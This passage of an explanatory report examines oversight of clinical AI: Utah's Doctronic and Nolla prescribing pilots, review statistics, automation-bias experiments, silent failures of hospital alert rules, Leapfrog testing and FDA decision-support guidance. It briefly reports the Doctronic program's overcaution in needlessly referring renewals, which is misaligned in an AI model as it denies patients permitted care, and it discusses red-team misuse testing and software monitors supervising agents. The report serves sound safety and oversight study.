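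Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there had been 200 requests, the program would have recommended about 144 renewals, and the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 95%. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the company had an interest in the result. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

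*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that State of Utah officials prepared for the medical board, also reports that reviewers agreed with the program as often as they agreed with one another. This makes the 9% less alarming, since some of it probably reflects ordinary differences between doctors. But the physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate using the information the program had gathered. If it had failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, they might not have known about the stay either, and could have agreed with the program and with one another for that reason.

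The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* includes an earlier update from about three months into the pilot, when neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company rated its disagreements with physicians as posing between no risk and "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the program found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the program's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

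About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Fierce Healthcare also quotes Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, as saying the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This change might help patients whom the program referred needlessly, but it would also alter the program the physicians had been reviewing. The state says it is in no hurry to reduce the program's overcaution.

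### What reading the drug list revealed

Some of the most useful criticism came from people who read the list of drugs. Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards objected to several entries, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. In Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the state proposed removing flecainide and tightening the rules for other drugs:

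- For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the program should ask about bleeding, signs of a bleed in the brain, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill. Any "yes" should send the case to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results, a physician's visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year after that.
- The program should never renew a short course of steroids. Patients on long-term prednisone would need a physician's visit at 60 days and then every three months.
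- For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, patients would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at 90 days.

Each of these is a rule with a condition, an action and sometimes a time limit, and experts could see that it was missing without waiting for a patient to be harmed. If an agent has learned its rules in readable form, clinicians should read them in the same way before the first stage begins. Reviewing individual decisions would have taken longer to reveal the problem with flecainide, because few patients take the drug.

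The memorandum mainly dealt with whether the program should need access to a patient's full medical record. A prescription record shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but the medical record may also show failing kidneys, a new pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. The state considered requiring either the medical record or a free video appointment. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to agree to one of these and document why any refuse.

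One of the state's arguments for the more lenient option is that the drug list already leaves out the drugs for which a full record matters most. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, which calls for blood tests before the program renews blood thinners and chlorthalidone, and lists kidney function as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug that was on the list from the start.

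### How the program compares with an ordinary refill

The state's stronger argument is that ordinary refills often get little scrutiny. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Online clinics renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they can't see. In most states, pharmacists can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. Utah allows a 30-day supply, or the quantity last dispensed, for drugs that are not controlled substances.

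This is a fair standard in principle. If a busy doctor would have approved the same renewal after ten seconds, it makes little sense to reject the program for lacking information the doctor would not have read. However, the memorandum acknowledges that precise national data on how closely doctors check refills are limited, so it is unclear how good the comparison group is.

The memorandum also acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. A pharmacist can also measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while Doctronic's program cannot (quoted in Drug Topics, 2026). The pilot mainly targets long-term illness, where changes over months matter most.

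Supporters emphasise the harm to patients who run out of medicine. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, Doctronic's founders argue that "the status quo is the biggest risk" and cite 125,000 American deaths a year from people not taking their medicines. Access is a real problem, and the memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But easier renewals could prevent only some of the deaths the founders cite. Matt Pavelle, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, a share in which he included people who cannot afford the drug. The pilot has not yet shown that faster renewals lead patients to take their medicines more reliably.

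Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that she hopes the pilot will show where AI can responsibly cut costs and widen access in "low-risk interactions". Critics dispute that renewals are low-risk. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argues that they often require individual judgement about whether a patient's condition has changed or a test is overdue. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in for a check-up, and that a quick online renewal could replace that visit. It also calls the pre-launch evidence limited. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of urgent-care consultations, where treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug. The program's treatment plan matched the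 clinician's in 99.2% of the study's 500 cases.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That is a reasonable defence of phase one, but it does not justify phase two, when a patient may have taken the drug before anyone reviews the decision. The American College of Physicians (2026) has since urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

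Some of the criticism has had an effect. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its memorandum, the state proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The slides for the medical board list changes to the pilot, including clearer liability terms, outside validation of the data and the removal of one drug. They also include a request for the board's help in assessing about 40 new proposals.

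### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots, for acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Nolla Health's acne program goes further than Doctronic's because it issues first prescriptions, but it can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample. The pilot is already prescribing for some patients, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

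The contract contains terms that Doctronic's lacked. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical harm from the program's output. It also provides for state-vetted outside auditors to receive de-identified patient data. The contract runs for 12 months from the launch.

Nolla's first stage is less than half as long as Doctronic's. That may be reasonable, because a badly chosen acne cream will usually do less damage than a badly chosen blood thinner. But the numbers in both pilots are small, so it is worth working out how much they can establish.

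### What 250 clean reviews can prove

The rule of three comes from a short calculation. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance that *n* reviews find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Decisions reviewed without an error | Highest compatible error rate | Errors per 20,000 patients at that rate |
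|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3.0% | about 590 |
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase) | 1.2% | about 240 |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | about 120 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases) | 0.24% | about 48 |

Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the program in its first year, so 20,000 is a reasonable figure. Even 250 clean reviews would not rule out 240 bad renewals, though the actual number might be far lower. Physicians queried 9% of the program's recommendations, so its reviews have not all been clean.

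Suppose one renewal in 1,000 leads to a serious injury. The chance that none of 250 patients would be seriously injured is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%. With 1,250 patients, the chance is still about 29%. Among 20,000 patients, about 20 would be seriously injured. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a serious injury, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

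Later sampling helps mainly with faults that recur. A 5% sample has a one-in-20 chance of including any given bad renewal. If a fault produces 20 bad renewals in a month, the chance of sampling at least one rises to about 64%, or 88% with a 10% sample. The reviewer still has to recognise the mistake, and a decision that looked sound may harm the patient weeks later. Doctronic must report harm it knows about, but it may not hear about a patient who goes to an emergency department with bleeding if the staff there don't know about the pilot.

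Pooling drugs makes the overall figure look more reassuring than it should. Blood thinners and related drugs account for five of the 192 entries on Doctronic's original list. If requests were spread evenly across the list, only six or seven of the first 250 patients would be renewing one. If the program got one in five of these renewals wrong and every other drug right, it would still be right 99.5% of the time overall, and there would be about a 21% chance of no errors among seven such patients.

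Counting 250 reviews per class would largely solve this problem for blood thinners, but not for flecainide, which shared the cardiovascular class with about 40 other drugs, including common blood pressure tablets.

The same problem would be worse for an agent with several learned rules. In 250 visits to a vertigo clinic, the three-test rule might apply nearly every time, while an exception for unstable necks might apply to five patients. The clinic would have good evidence about the three-test rule but almost none about the exception. It should count reviews for each rule separately and keep rarely used rules at the approval stage, even after the common ones have moved to a later stage.

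### How well do clinicians catch mistakes?

All these calculations assume that a physician who reviews an error will recognize it. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice suggest that many will accept the error instead, a tendency known as automation bias.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible for sudden breathing failure in written cases. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a model with a built-in bias lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased version kept diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. This closely resembles a wrong learned rule, because it gives bad advice about the same kind of patient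 every time.

Some of the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the biased models, which was not reliably better than the result for clinicians who saw no explanation. So showing a reviewer where a recommendation came from may not be enough.

Doctors trained to use AI can also be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, into two groups. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice throughout, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning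 and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced and very experienced readers both chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced readers were correct 20% of the time and the very experienced readers 46%.

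All three experiments took place away from real patients, and doctors may be more careful when someone's health is at stake. They may also be less careful at the end of a long queue of refills. Either way, an agreement rate measures the reviewers as well as the program. Let *e* be the share of the program's recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of sound ones that they query anyway. Then:

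share queried = *e* · *d* + (1 − *e*) · *f*

Doctronic's physicians queried 9% of the recommendations to renew, but the published figures don't establish how many of those recommendations were wrong. The share would be about 1% if the physicians caught 90% of the wrong ones and needlessly queried 8% of the sound ones, but 16% if they caught only 30% and needlessly queried 5%.

A clean record is also weaker evidence if reviewers miss errors. If they catch half of all errors, 250 reviews with no error found are compatible with a true error rate as high as about 2.4%, instead of 1.2%. A hospital could estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, *d*, by secretly adding some recommendations it knows are wrong to the queue and blocking them from reaching the pharmacy. Without such a test, the hospital can't tell whether reviewers found no errors because the agent made very few or because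 they trusted it too much to notice them.

### Making the review easier to do well

One approach is to stop the agent from advising the patient until a physician has approved its plan. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* with guardrailed AMIE, a version of Google's experimental medical chatbot. The chatbot interviews the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. It then writes a summary with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan. A primary care physician reviews and edits the summary before anything goes to the patient.

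Researchers compared a chatbot with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians in 60 simulated consultations. Like the chatbot, the clinicians had to interview patients without giving any advice, and other physicians reviewed their plans. The chatbot took better histories, wrote better summaries and proposed better diagnoses and plans. Reviewing its work also took physicians less time than conducting a whole consultation had taken in earlier research. The ban on giving advice may have favoured the chatbot, since clinicians don't normally work that way.

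This design makes it clear who is responsible and ensures that a physician sees the plan before the patient does. But the physician still starts from a finished and probably persuasive plan, which is when automation bias arises. A hospital could reduce the bias by having physicians record their own decision before they see the agent's, at least for a random sample of cases. This would take longer, and it would work only if the physicians could get information that the agent had not gathered.

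Reviewers of learned rules also need to see more than one case at a time. Suppose the vertigo agent has wrongly learned to skip the Hallpike test for patients over 80. A doctor who approves its orders one by one may find a plausible reason for each omission, such as frailty or a sore neck. If the screen showed the rule and the last 30 patients the agent had applied it to, the doctor would be much more likely to notice that all 30 had missed the test and that nobody had examined their necks.

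## Re-checking rules in use: the experience of hospital decision support

A rule can pass every check before release and still fail later because something around it changes. Hospitals have long seen this happen with clinical decision support. People wrote most of these rules by hand and knew what each one was for, yet many have stopped working without anyone noticing.

### An alert that faded away

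*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that often causes an underactive thyroid. The hospital wanted patients on amiodarone to have a thyroid test every year. If a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had no test from the past year on record, an alert suggested ordering one.

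The record system identified each drug by a number. In November 2009 amiodarone's number changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, which still checked for 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old number in their records, so their alerts still appeared. Those who started later had the new number and never triggered the alert. Because the alert applied only after a patient's first year on the drug, the error had no visible effect for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as earlier patients came off the drug and new ones started it.

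In February 2013 one of the researchers happened to choose this alert to demonstrate the system, and it failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital corrected it the next day. To estimate the damage, the researchers fitted a trend to the daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for quieter weekends:

missing alerts = 33,293 expected − 23,519 shown = 9,774

About 29% of the expected alerts never appeared. The number of patients affected was smaller than the number of missing alerts, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times. The study does not estimate how many patients were harmed.

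The medical content of the rule was correct throughout, so the rule would have passed every yearly comparison with the guidelines. A learned rule could fail in the same way. If a vertigo clinic introduced a new diagnosis code for an unstable neck, the agent's exception would no longer cover newly diagnosed patients, and the agent would start ordering Hallpike tests for them.

### How often rules fail, and who notices

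After the amiodarone discovery, the Boston team plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and found another silent failure. An alert for lead testing in two-year-olds had stopped for 850 days, during which it should have appeared about 176,708 times.

Users reported the other two failures almost at once. In one, a software upgrade caused many wrong reminders, including one to give a healthy two-month-old boy a mammogram. In the other, which still took weeks to fix, a drug classification service stopped recognising aspirin and similar drugs, so doctors received alerts to prescribe them to heart patients who were already taking them.

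Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction and 19 saw them at least once a year. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list and may have seen more malfunctions than most.

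A later study, Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, classified 68 failures at 14 American sites.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in building the rule | 14 | An analyst entered the wrong age limit |
| Mistake in designing the rule | 11 | A rule meant for all heparins left out one type |
| New code or term | 10 | A rule did not include a new brand of an epilepsy drug |
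| Fault in the record software | 10 | An import routine scrambled diagnosis codes |
| Move between computer systems | 7 | Staff released a rule that they were still testing |
| New kind of value | 6 | The system began storing weights in kilograms instead of pounds |
| Other | 10 | An outside service stopped responding |

Of the 68 rules, 37 were faulty from the day they went live, so better testing before release might have caught them. The other 31 worked at first and failed later, usually after a change somewhere else.

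Users reported 37 of the failures, analysts found 17 by examining how often alerts appeared, and ordinary testing found only five. In 33 cases an alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should. Missing alerts are probably more common than these counts suggest, because most cases came from people who already knew about them, and users are much more likely to report an unwanted alert than a missing one.

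An agent that stopped ordering one of the vertigo tests could escape notice for the same reason.

### The Leapfrog test

One way to find silent failures is to give the system a case in which it should react. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that publishes hospital safety ratings, has included such a test in its annual survey since 2008. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes the test. The hospital downloads fictional patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them in its own record system as if it had admitted them. A clinician then orders specified drugs for them and notes any warnings. Most of the orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. Examples in the Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) include a tenfold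 overdose of the heart drug digoxin and, for a patient with asthma, a type of beta-blocker that can make asthma worse.

score = dangerous orders that trigger the right warning / all dangerous orders the hospital was able to enter

A system that warned about everything would otherwise score 100%, so the test includes harmless control orders. Leapfrog rejects the results of hospitals that report too many warnings on these. Hospitals have six hours to complete the test, and each gets a slightly different set of questions, which makes it harder to prepare for specific ones.

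The average score rose slowly between 2009, when 157 hospitals took the test, and 2018, when 1,812 did.

| Type of check | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic, such as allergies and drug interactions | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced, such as age, diagnosis and laboratory results | 29.6% | 46.1% |

In 2018, hospitals did best on allergies, catching 98.4% of orders for drugs the patient was allergic to, but they caught only 33.2% of orders for drugs that were unsafe given the patient's diagnosis. The diagnosis check resembles the exception for unstable necks, because the system has to connect an order with something elsewhere in the patient's record.

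More recent figures are harder to compare. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) puts recent overall scores at about 75% but does not give a year. Leapfrog has also reorganised the test since 2019. Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* reports that the share of hospitals meeting its standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025. Under the current standard (Leapfrog Group, *Factsheet*, 2026), a hospital must enter at least 85% of its drug orders by computer and catch at least 60% of the dangerous test orders, so it can pass while missing 40% of them.

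Co and colleagues also show how much scores depend on local settings. They tested Medi-Span, a commercial database of drug rules, with every alert switched on, and it scored 94%. The hospitals that used it averaged only 61.1% in 2017 and 68.8% in 2019. Switching on every alert would overwhelm a hospital's doctors, so 94% is not a realistic target. Some of the researchers also work for Medi-Span's maker. Even in one group of 16 hospitals that shared a record system and a drug database, scores in 2024 ranged from 26% to 89%. A learned rule that works at one hospital therefore needs another check at the next, even if both belong to the same group.

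The Leapfrog test is an external check because outside experts choose the orders and the expected warnings. It also tests what the live system does, which depends on codes, settings and connections as well as on the written rule. The demonstration that exposed the amiodarone fault was a similar check, but it found the fault by luck.

The test does not show whether doctors heed the warnings. Hospitals run it themselves and report their own results. The fictional patients also have tidier records than real ones. Co and colleagues note that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date, so a warning that works in the test may never appear for a real pregnant patient. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which hospitals with higher scores had fewer preventable drug injuries. This is encouraging, but those hospitals may also be more careful in other ways.

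A vertigo clinic could keep a small set of fictional patients, perhaps 20, including one with an unstable neck and one with signs of a stroke, and check which tests its agent orders for each. If faults begin at random times, the average wait until the next check is half the interval between checks, so a fault would stay in place for about six months on average with yearly checks and three or four days with weekly ones.

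The clinic should run the test on the live system but keep the orders from reaching staff. Some of the rules in the 68 cases worked on a hospital's test system but failed on the live one because the two had different settings.

### Owners, records and off switches

The hospital's records were little help when the Boston team tried to find out why the lead alert had stopped. Staff were supposed to log every change by hand, but that log showed no changes to this rule since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty. The team eventually had old backup tapes restored and found that someone had added two conditions, on the patient's sex and smoking status, without specifying which values should count. The computer treated both conditions as false, so the alert could never appear. Whoever made the change had probably opened the wrong rule.

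Each learned rule should therefore have an entry in a register that records its purpose, the evidence for it, the codes it relies on and every change to it. Each rule also needs an owner, a deputy and a review date. One hospital in the later study had a flu vaccination alert that a staff member had to switch on each autumn. In two separate years that person was on leave and the alert stayed off.

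Wright and colleagues recommend that someone other than its author test each rule, and that hospitals retest existing rules after any change to decision support and after any major upgrade. They also want the people who change drug and laboratory codes to tell those who maintain the rules about the changes. For an agent, the register could automate part of this by listing every learned rule that uses a code before anyone changes that code.

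Staff also need a quick way to switch off a rule that is causing harm. This is simpler for an alert than for an agent, because doctors continue to order tests as before when an alert is off. If a clinic switches off the rule by which its agent orders the three vertigo tests, nobody may be left to order them. The switch should therefore hand the decision to a named clinician. It should also record who used it and why. Twelve of the 29 officers in the survey said that somebody had switched a rule on or off by accident.

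### What overrides reveal

Doctors can usually override an alert, and a rule that they nearly always override is probably not helping, even though it may be formally correct. Leapfrog's guidance gives the example of captopril and hydrochlorothiazide, two blood pressure drugs that do interact. The guidance lists the interaction as low priority, and the test now marks it as a fault if a hospital interrupts doctors with a warning about it. Classen, Longhurst and colleagues say in *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (2023) that poor design leads doctors to override many alerts. Too many alerts can also teach doctors to ignore the important ones.

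A high override rate does not show what is wrong with an alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) notes that the circumstances of overriding vary between organisations. Doctors' comments can help identify the fault. In one of the 68 cases, doctors kept rejecting an alert that suggested insulin for emergency patients, with comments such as "Patient already received insulin". The rule had a logic error that made it miss some earlier doses.

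A low override rate is even harder to interpret for an agent that acts. Clinicians may trust the agent too much, as with the reviews in a staged release, and they can't cancel an order that the agent failed to place. A clinic should record the tests that doctors add as well as those they cancel. If doctors add the Hallpike test to one in five of the agent's visits, the agent's rule for ordering it is probably too narrow.

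### Why learned rules can age faster

A hand-written rule goes out of date when medical knowledge or the hospital's software changes. A learned rule does too, and because the agent learned it by watching clinicians, it also goes out of date when their habits change, as they did with hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19.

Co and colleagues expect AI-based decision support to vary even more between hospitals than hand-written rules do. They warn that small changes in the incoming data can make its performance drift, and that a system that continues to learn will also change itself. Tests of the original version would then be weak evidence of how the current one performs.

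One remedy is to give older evidence less weight. If the weight of a visit halves every *h* years, a visit from *t* years ago counts as:

weight = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

With a half-life of six months, a visit from two years ago counts one sixteenth as much as one from today. The agent adapts sooner but has less evidence. If a doctor sees *r* relevant patients a year and the half-life is *h* years, the weights of all past visits add up to at most *rh*/ln 2. The least busy neurologist in Rostov sees about 34 vertigo patients a year, so with a six-month half-life the records would count as at most about 25 current patients, however far back they went. A two-year half-life would raise the limit to about 98, but the agent would take longer to drop an old habit.

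Different rules need different half-lives. How clinicians examine a dizzy patient may change little in ten years, while treatment for a new virus can change in weeks. Shortening the half-life can also make things worse if clinicians' recent habits are bad.

### Changing or withdrawing a rule

Norm revision is the study of how to change rules that no longer serve their purpose. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for revising prohibitions that have three parts: a condition that triggers the ban, a forbidden state and a deadline that ends the ban. In the paper's main example, a vehicle that enters the second kilometre of a motorway must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. The three-test rule fits this form if it is written as a ban on sending a patient home before all three results are on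 record.

The method needs a set of recorded episodes that somebody has labelled good or bad. In the traffic experiments, the labels combined each vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions and travel time. The program generates possible revisions and chooses among them according to how well they separate good episodes from bad:

accuracy = (good episodes allowed + bad episodes forbidden) / all episodes

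Deciding whether a perfect rule exists is computationally hard (NP-complete), so the program looks for a better rule instead. In a traffic simulator, the revised rules were significantly more accurate than the originals.

Suppose reviewers in the vertigo clinic label 200 visits as sound or unsound. The three-test rule allows 150 of the 170 sound visits and forbids 20 of the 30 unsound ones, so its accuracy is 170/200, or 85%. In 15 of the 20 sound visits it forbids, the doctor skipped the Hallpike test because the patient had an unstable neck. An exception for such patients would raise the accuracy to 185/200, or 92.5%, provided it did not allow any more unsound visits.

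Accuracy is a poor guide when serious mistakes are rare. If one visit in 500 is unsound, a rule that forbids nothing is 99.8% accurate. A clinic should count the unsound visits a rule allows separately from the sound visits it blocks, and give more weight to the error that does more harm. The labels can also mislead, as good outcomes did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. The clinic should therefore treat each revision as a new rule and repeat the earlier checks on it.

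While the evidence about a rule is uncertain, the clinic can send it back for approval or suspend it without deleting it. For example, a rule that fails a test on a fictional patient could return to the approval stage. A new safety warning might justify suspending the rule the same day.

An agent can relearn a deleted rule from old records, because they still contain the behaviour it learned the rule from. For example, an agent retrained on records from the first wave of COVID-19 could learn to prescribe hydroxychloroquine again. The register should therefore keep a list of withdrawn rules that the agent checks before it adopts a new rule.

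### Software that watches the agent

Some of this monitoring can run automatically. One hospital in Wright and colleagues' collection used an outside service to judge whether scans were appropriate. A connection fault blocked the service's replies for four days, and no doctor complained. An automated monitor detected the problem because the number of alerts had fallen from more than 1,000 a day to zero.

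This works less well for rules that apply rarely. If suitable patients arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of seeing none for *t* years is:

*P*(none) = e^(−*λt*)

A monitor that raises the alarm when this chance falls below 1% takes 4.6/*λ* years to do so, or about seven weeks for a rule that applies to 34 patients a year. An exception that applies to five patients a year could fail for 11 months before the alarm, so the clinic would do better to test it with fictional patients.

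More ambitious designs would have software supervise the agent's decisions as well as count them. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) proposes checks at three levels. During a visit, the software would look for missing data, contradictions and unreliable recommendations. Across the clinic, it would track how often staff override the agent and watch for unusual behavior by the agent. Over longer periods, it would look for declining performance and for differences between groups of patients. The paper advises against letting the agent change itself without oversight, and recommends logging the findings and tying them to an update policy set in advance. These proposals come from a viewpoint article and have not been tested in a trial. The evidence from working hospitals covers much simpler monitors, such as the one that detected the missing scan alerts.

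A supervisor also needs its own sources of information. When the drug classification service in Boston stopped recognising aspirin, a second program that relied on it would also have found no suitable drug among the patients' medications.

Even an independent supervisor could produce too many false alarms. Suppose it checks 200 orders a day and, on average, one order in 500 is wrong. If it catches 90% of the wrong orders and wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones, it will raise about four alarms a day, and only about one in 12 will be real. Staff might soon override the supervisor as routinely as they override bad alerts, so the clinic would need to track those overrides as well.

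## What regulators require of decision-support software and agents

Hospitals mostly choose how closely to monitor their clinical rules. The legal requirements for the software depend on whether it counts as a medical device. In the United States, that depends largely on whether a clinician can check the reasoning behind each recommendation.

### The four criteria

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, reads the law. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

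- Signals: it does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitors.
- Information: it works with medical information about a patient, or with other medical information such as guidelines and published studies.
- Recommendation: it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- Independent review: it lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

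Whether software counts as a device can depend on small differences in the data it uses. A single glucose result and a radiologist's written report are information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern and the scan itself is an image. Software that advises patients instead of professionals remains a device.

So that clinicians can independently review the software's advice, FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, how they built and tested it, and what is missing from the patient's record. Software for urgent decisions fails the independent-review criterion because the clinician has too little time for that review, so a program that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis is a device.

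The criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible. FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation, but it does not generally ask for proof that clinicians review the advice in practice. The lack of such a requirement is a weakness, given the experiment in which explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model.

### What changed in January 2026

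FDA issued its first final guidance on these criteria in September 2022, replaced it on 6 January 2026, and reissued the new version with minor corrections on 29 January. None of these versions is legally binding.

The biggest change is for software that gives only one recommendation. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* quotes the 2022 text, under which software was a device if it gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options". FDA still holds that a specific output fails the recommendation criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The software is still legally a device, so FDA could reverse this policy without a change in the law.

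The FDA gives examples of the limits. A program may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, but not if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. It may estimate the risk of future heart disease, but not the risk of a heart attack in the next 24 hours.

The developer makes the first judgement about whether only one option is appropriate. This is risky for learned rules because, if every doctor in a clinic does the same thing, the records used to train the agent will contain only that option, whether or not it is a good one.

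FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias. According to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, in 2022 FDA considered this bias and time pressure when deciding whether software replaced a clinician's judgement, which is part of the recommendation criterion. It now considers both under the independent review criterion. Slides from an FDA webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), confirm that time pressure still counts under independent review. Software has to meet all four criteria, so the move makes little practical difference to urgent advice.

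The FDA's definition of automation bias covers both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A doctor who forgets the Hallpike test because the software didn't list it makes the second kind of error, and an explanation of the listed tests would not necessarily prevent it.

Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026 FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. That guidance, which came from an international forum of regulators, called for evaluating whether the software's output has a real link to the patient's condition, whether the program processes its data correctly, and whether the result is useful for the intended patients. In *FDA Asked the Question It Already Answered*, techinhsr objects that FDA held no public comment period and offered no replacement. The guidance FDA reissued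 three weeks later still cites the forum's version among the policies FDA intends to follow. Developers still have a legal duty to show that a device is safe and effective, but they now have less official advice on how to do so.

### One learned rule in three forms

An agent in an American vertigo clinic might learn that patients who get dizzy when they change position should have a Hallpike test, unless they have an unstable neck. The agent's legal status depends on how the clinic uses it.

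| How the clinic uses the rule | Is it a device? | Evidence FDA would need before use |
|---|---|---|
| The software suggests the test to a doctor and shows its evidence | Probably not | None |
| The software suggests the test without the evidence | Yes | Tests of the software and of its advice, in proportion to the risk |
| An agent orders the test itself | Almost certainly | The same, plus evidence that it acts safely without prior approval |

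Software that shows its evidence might list the Hallpike test first among the tests to consider. It would also show the guideline, the number of visits the agent learned from, how the rule performed on other patients, and a warning that the record does not mention the patient's neck. FDA explicitly accepts software that uses symptoms to give a doctor a prioritized list of diagnostic tests. Positional dizziness is not usually an emergency, so the doctor has time to read the explanation. The software would fail the signals criterion if it also analysed recordings of the patient's eye movements.

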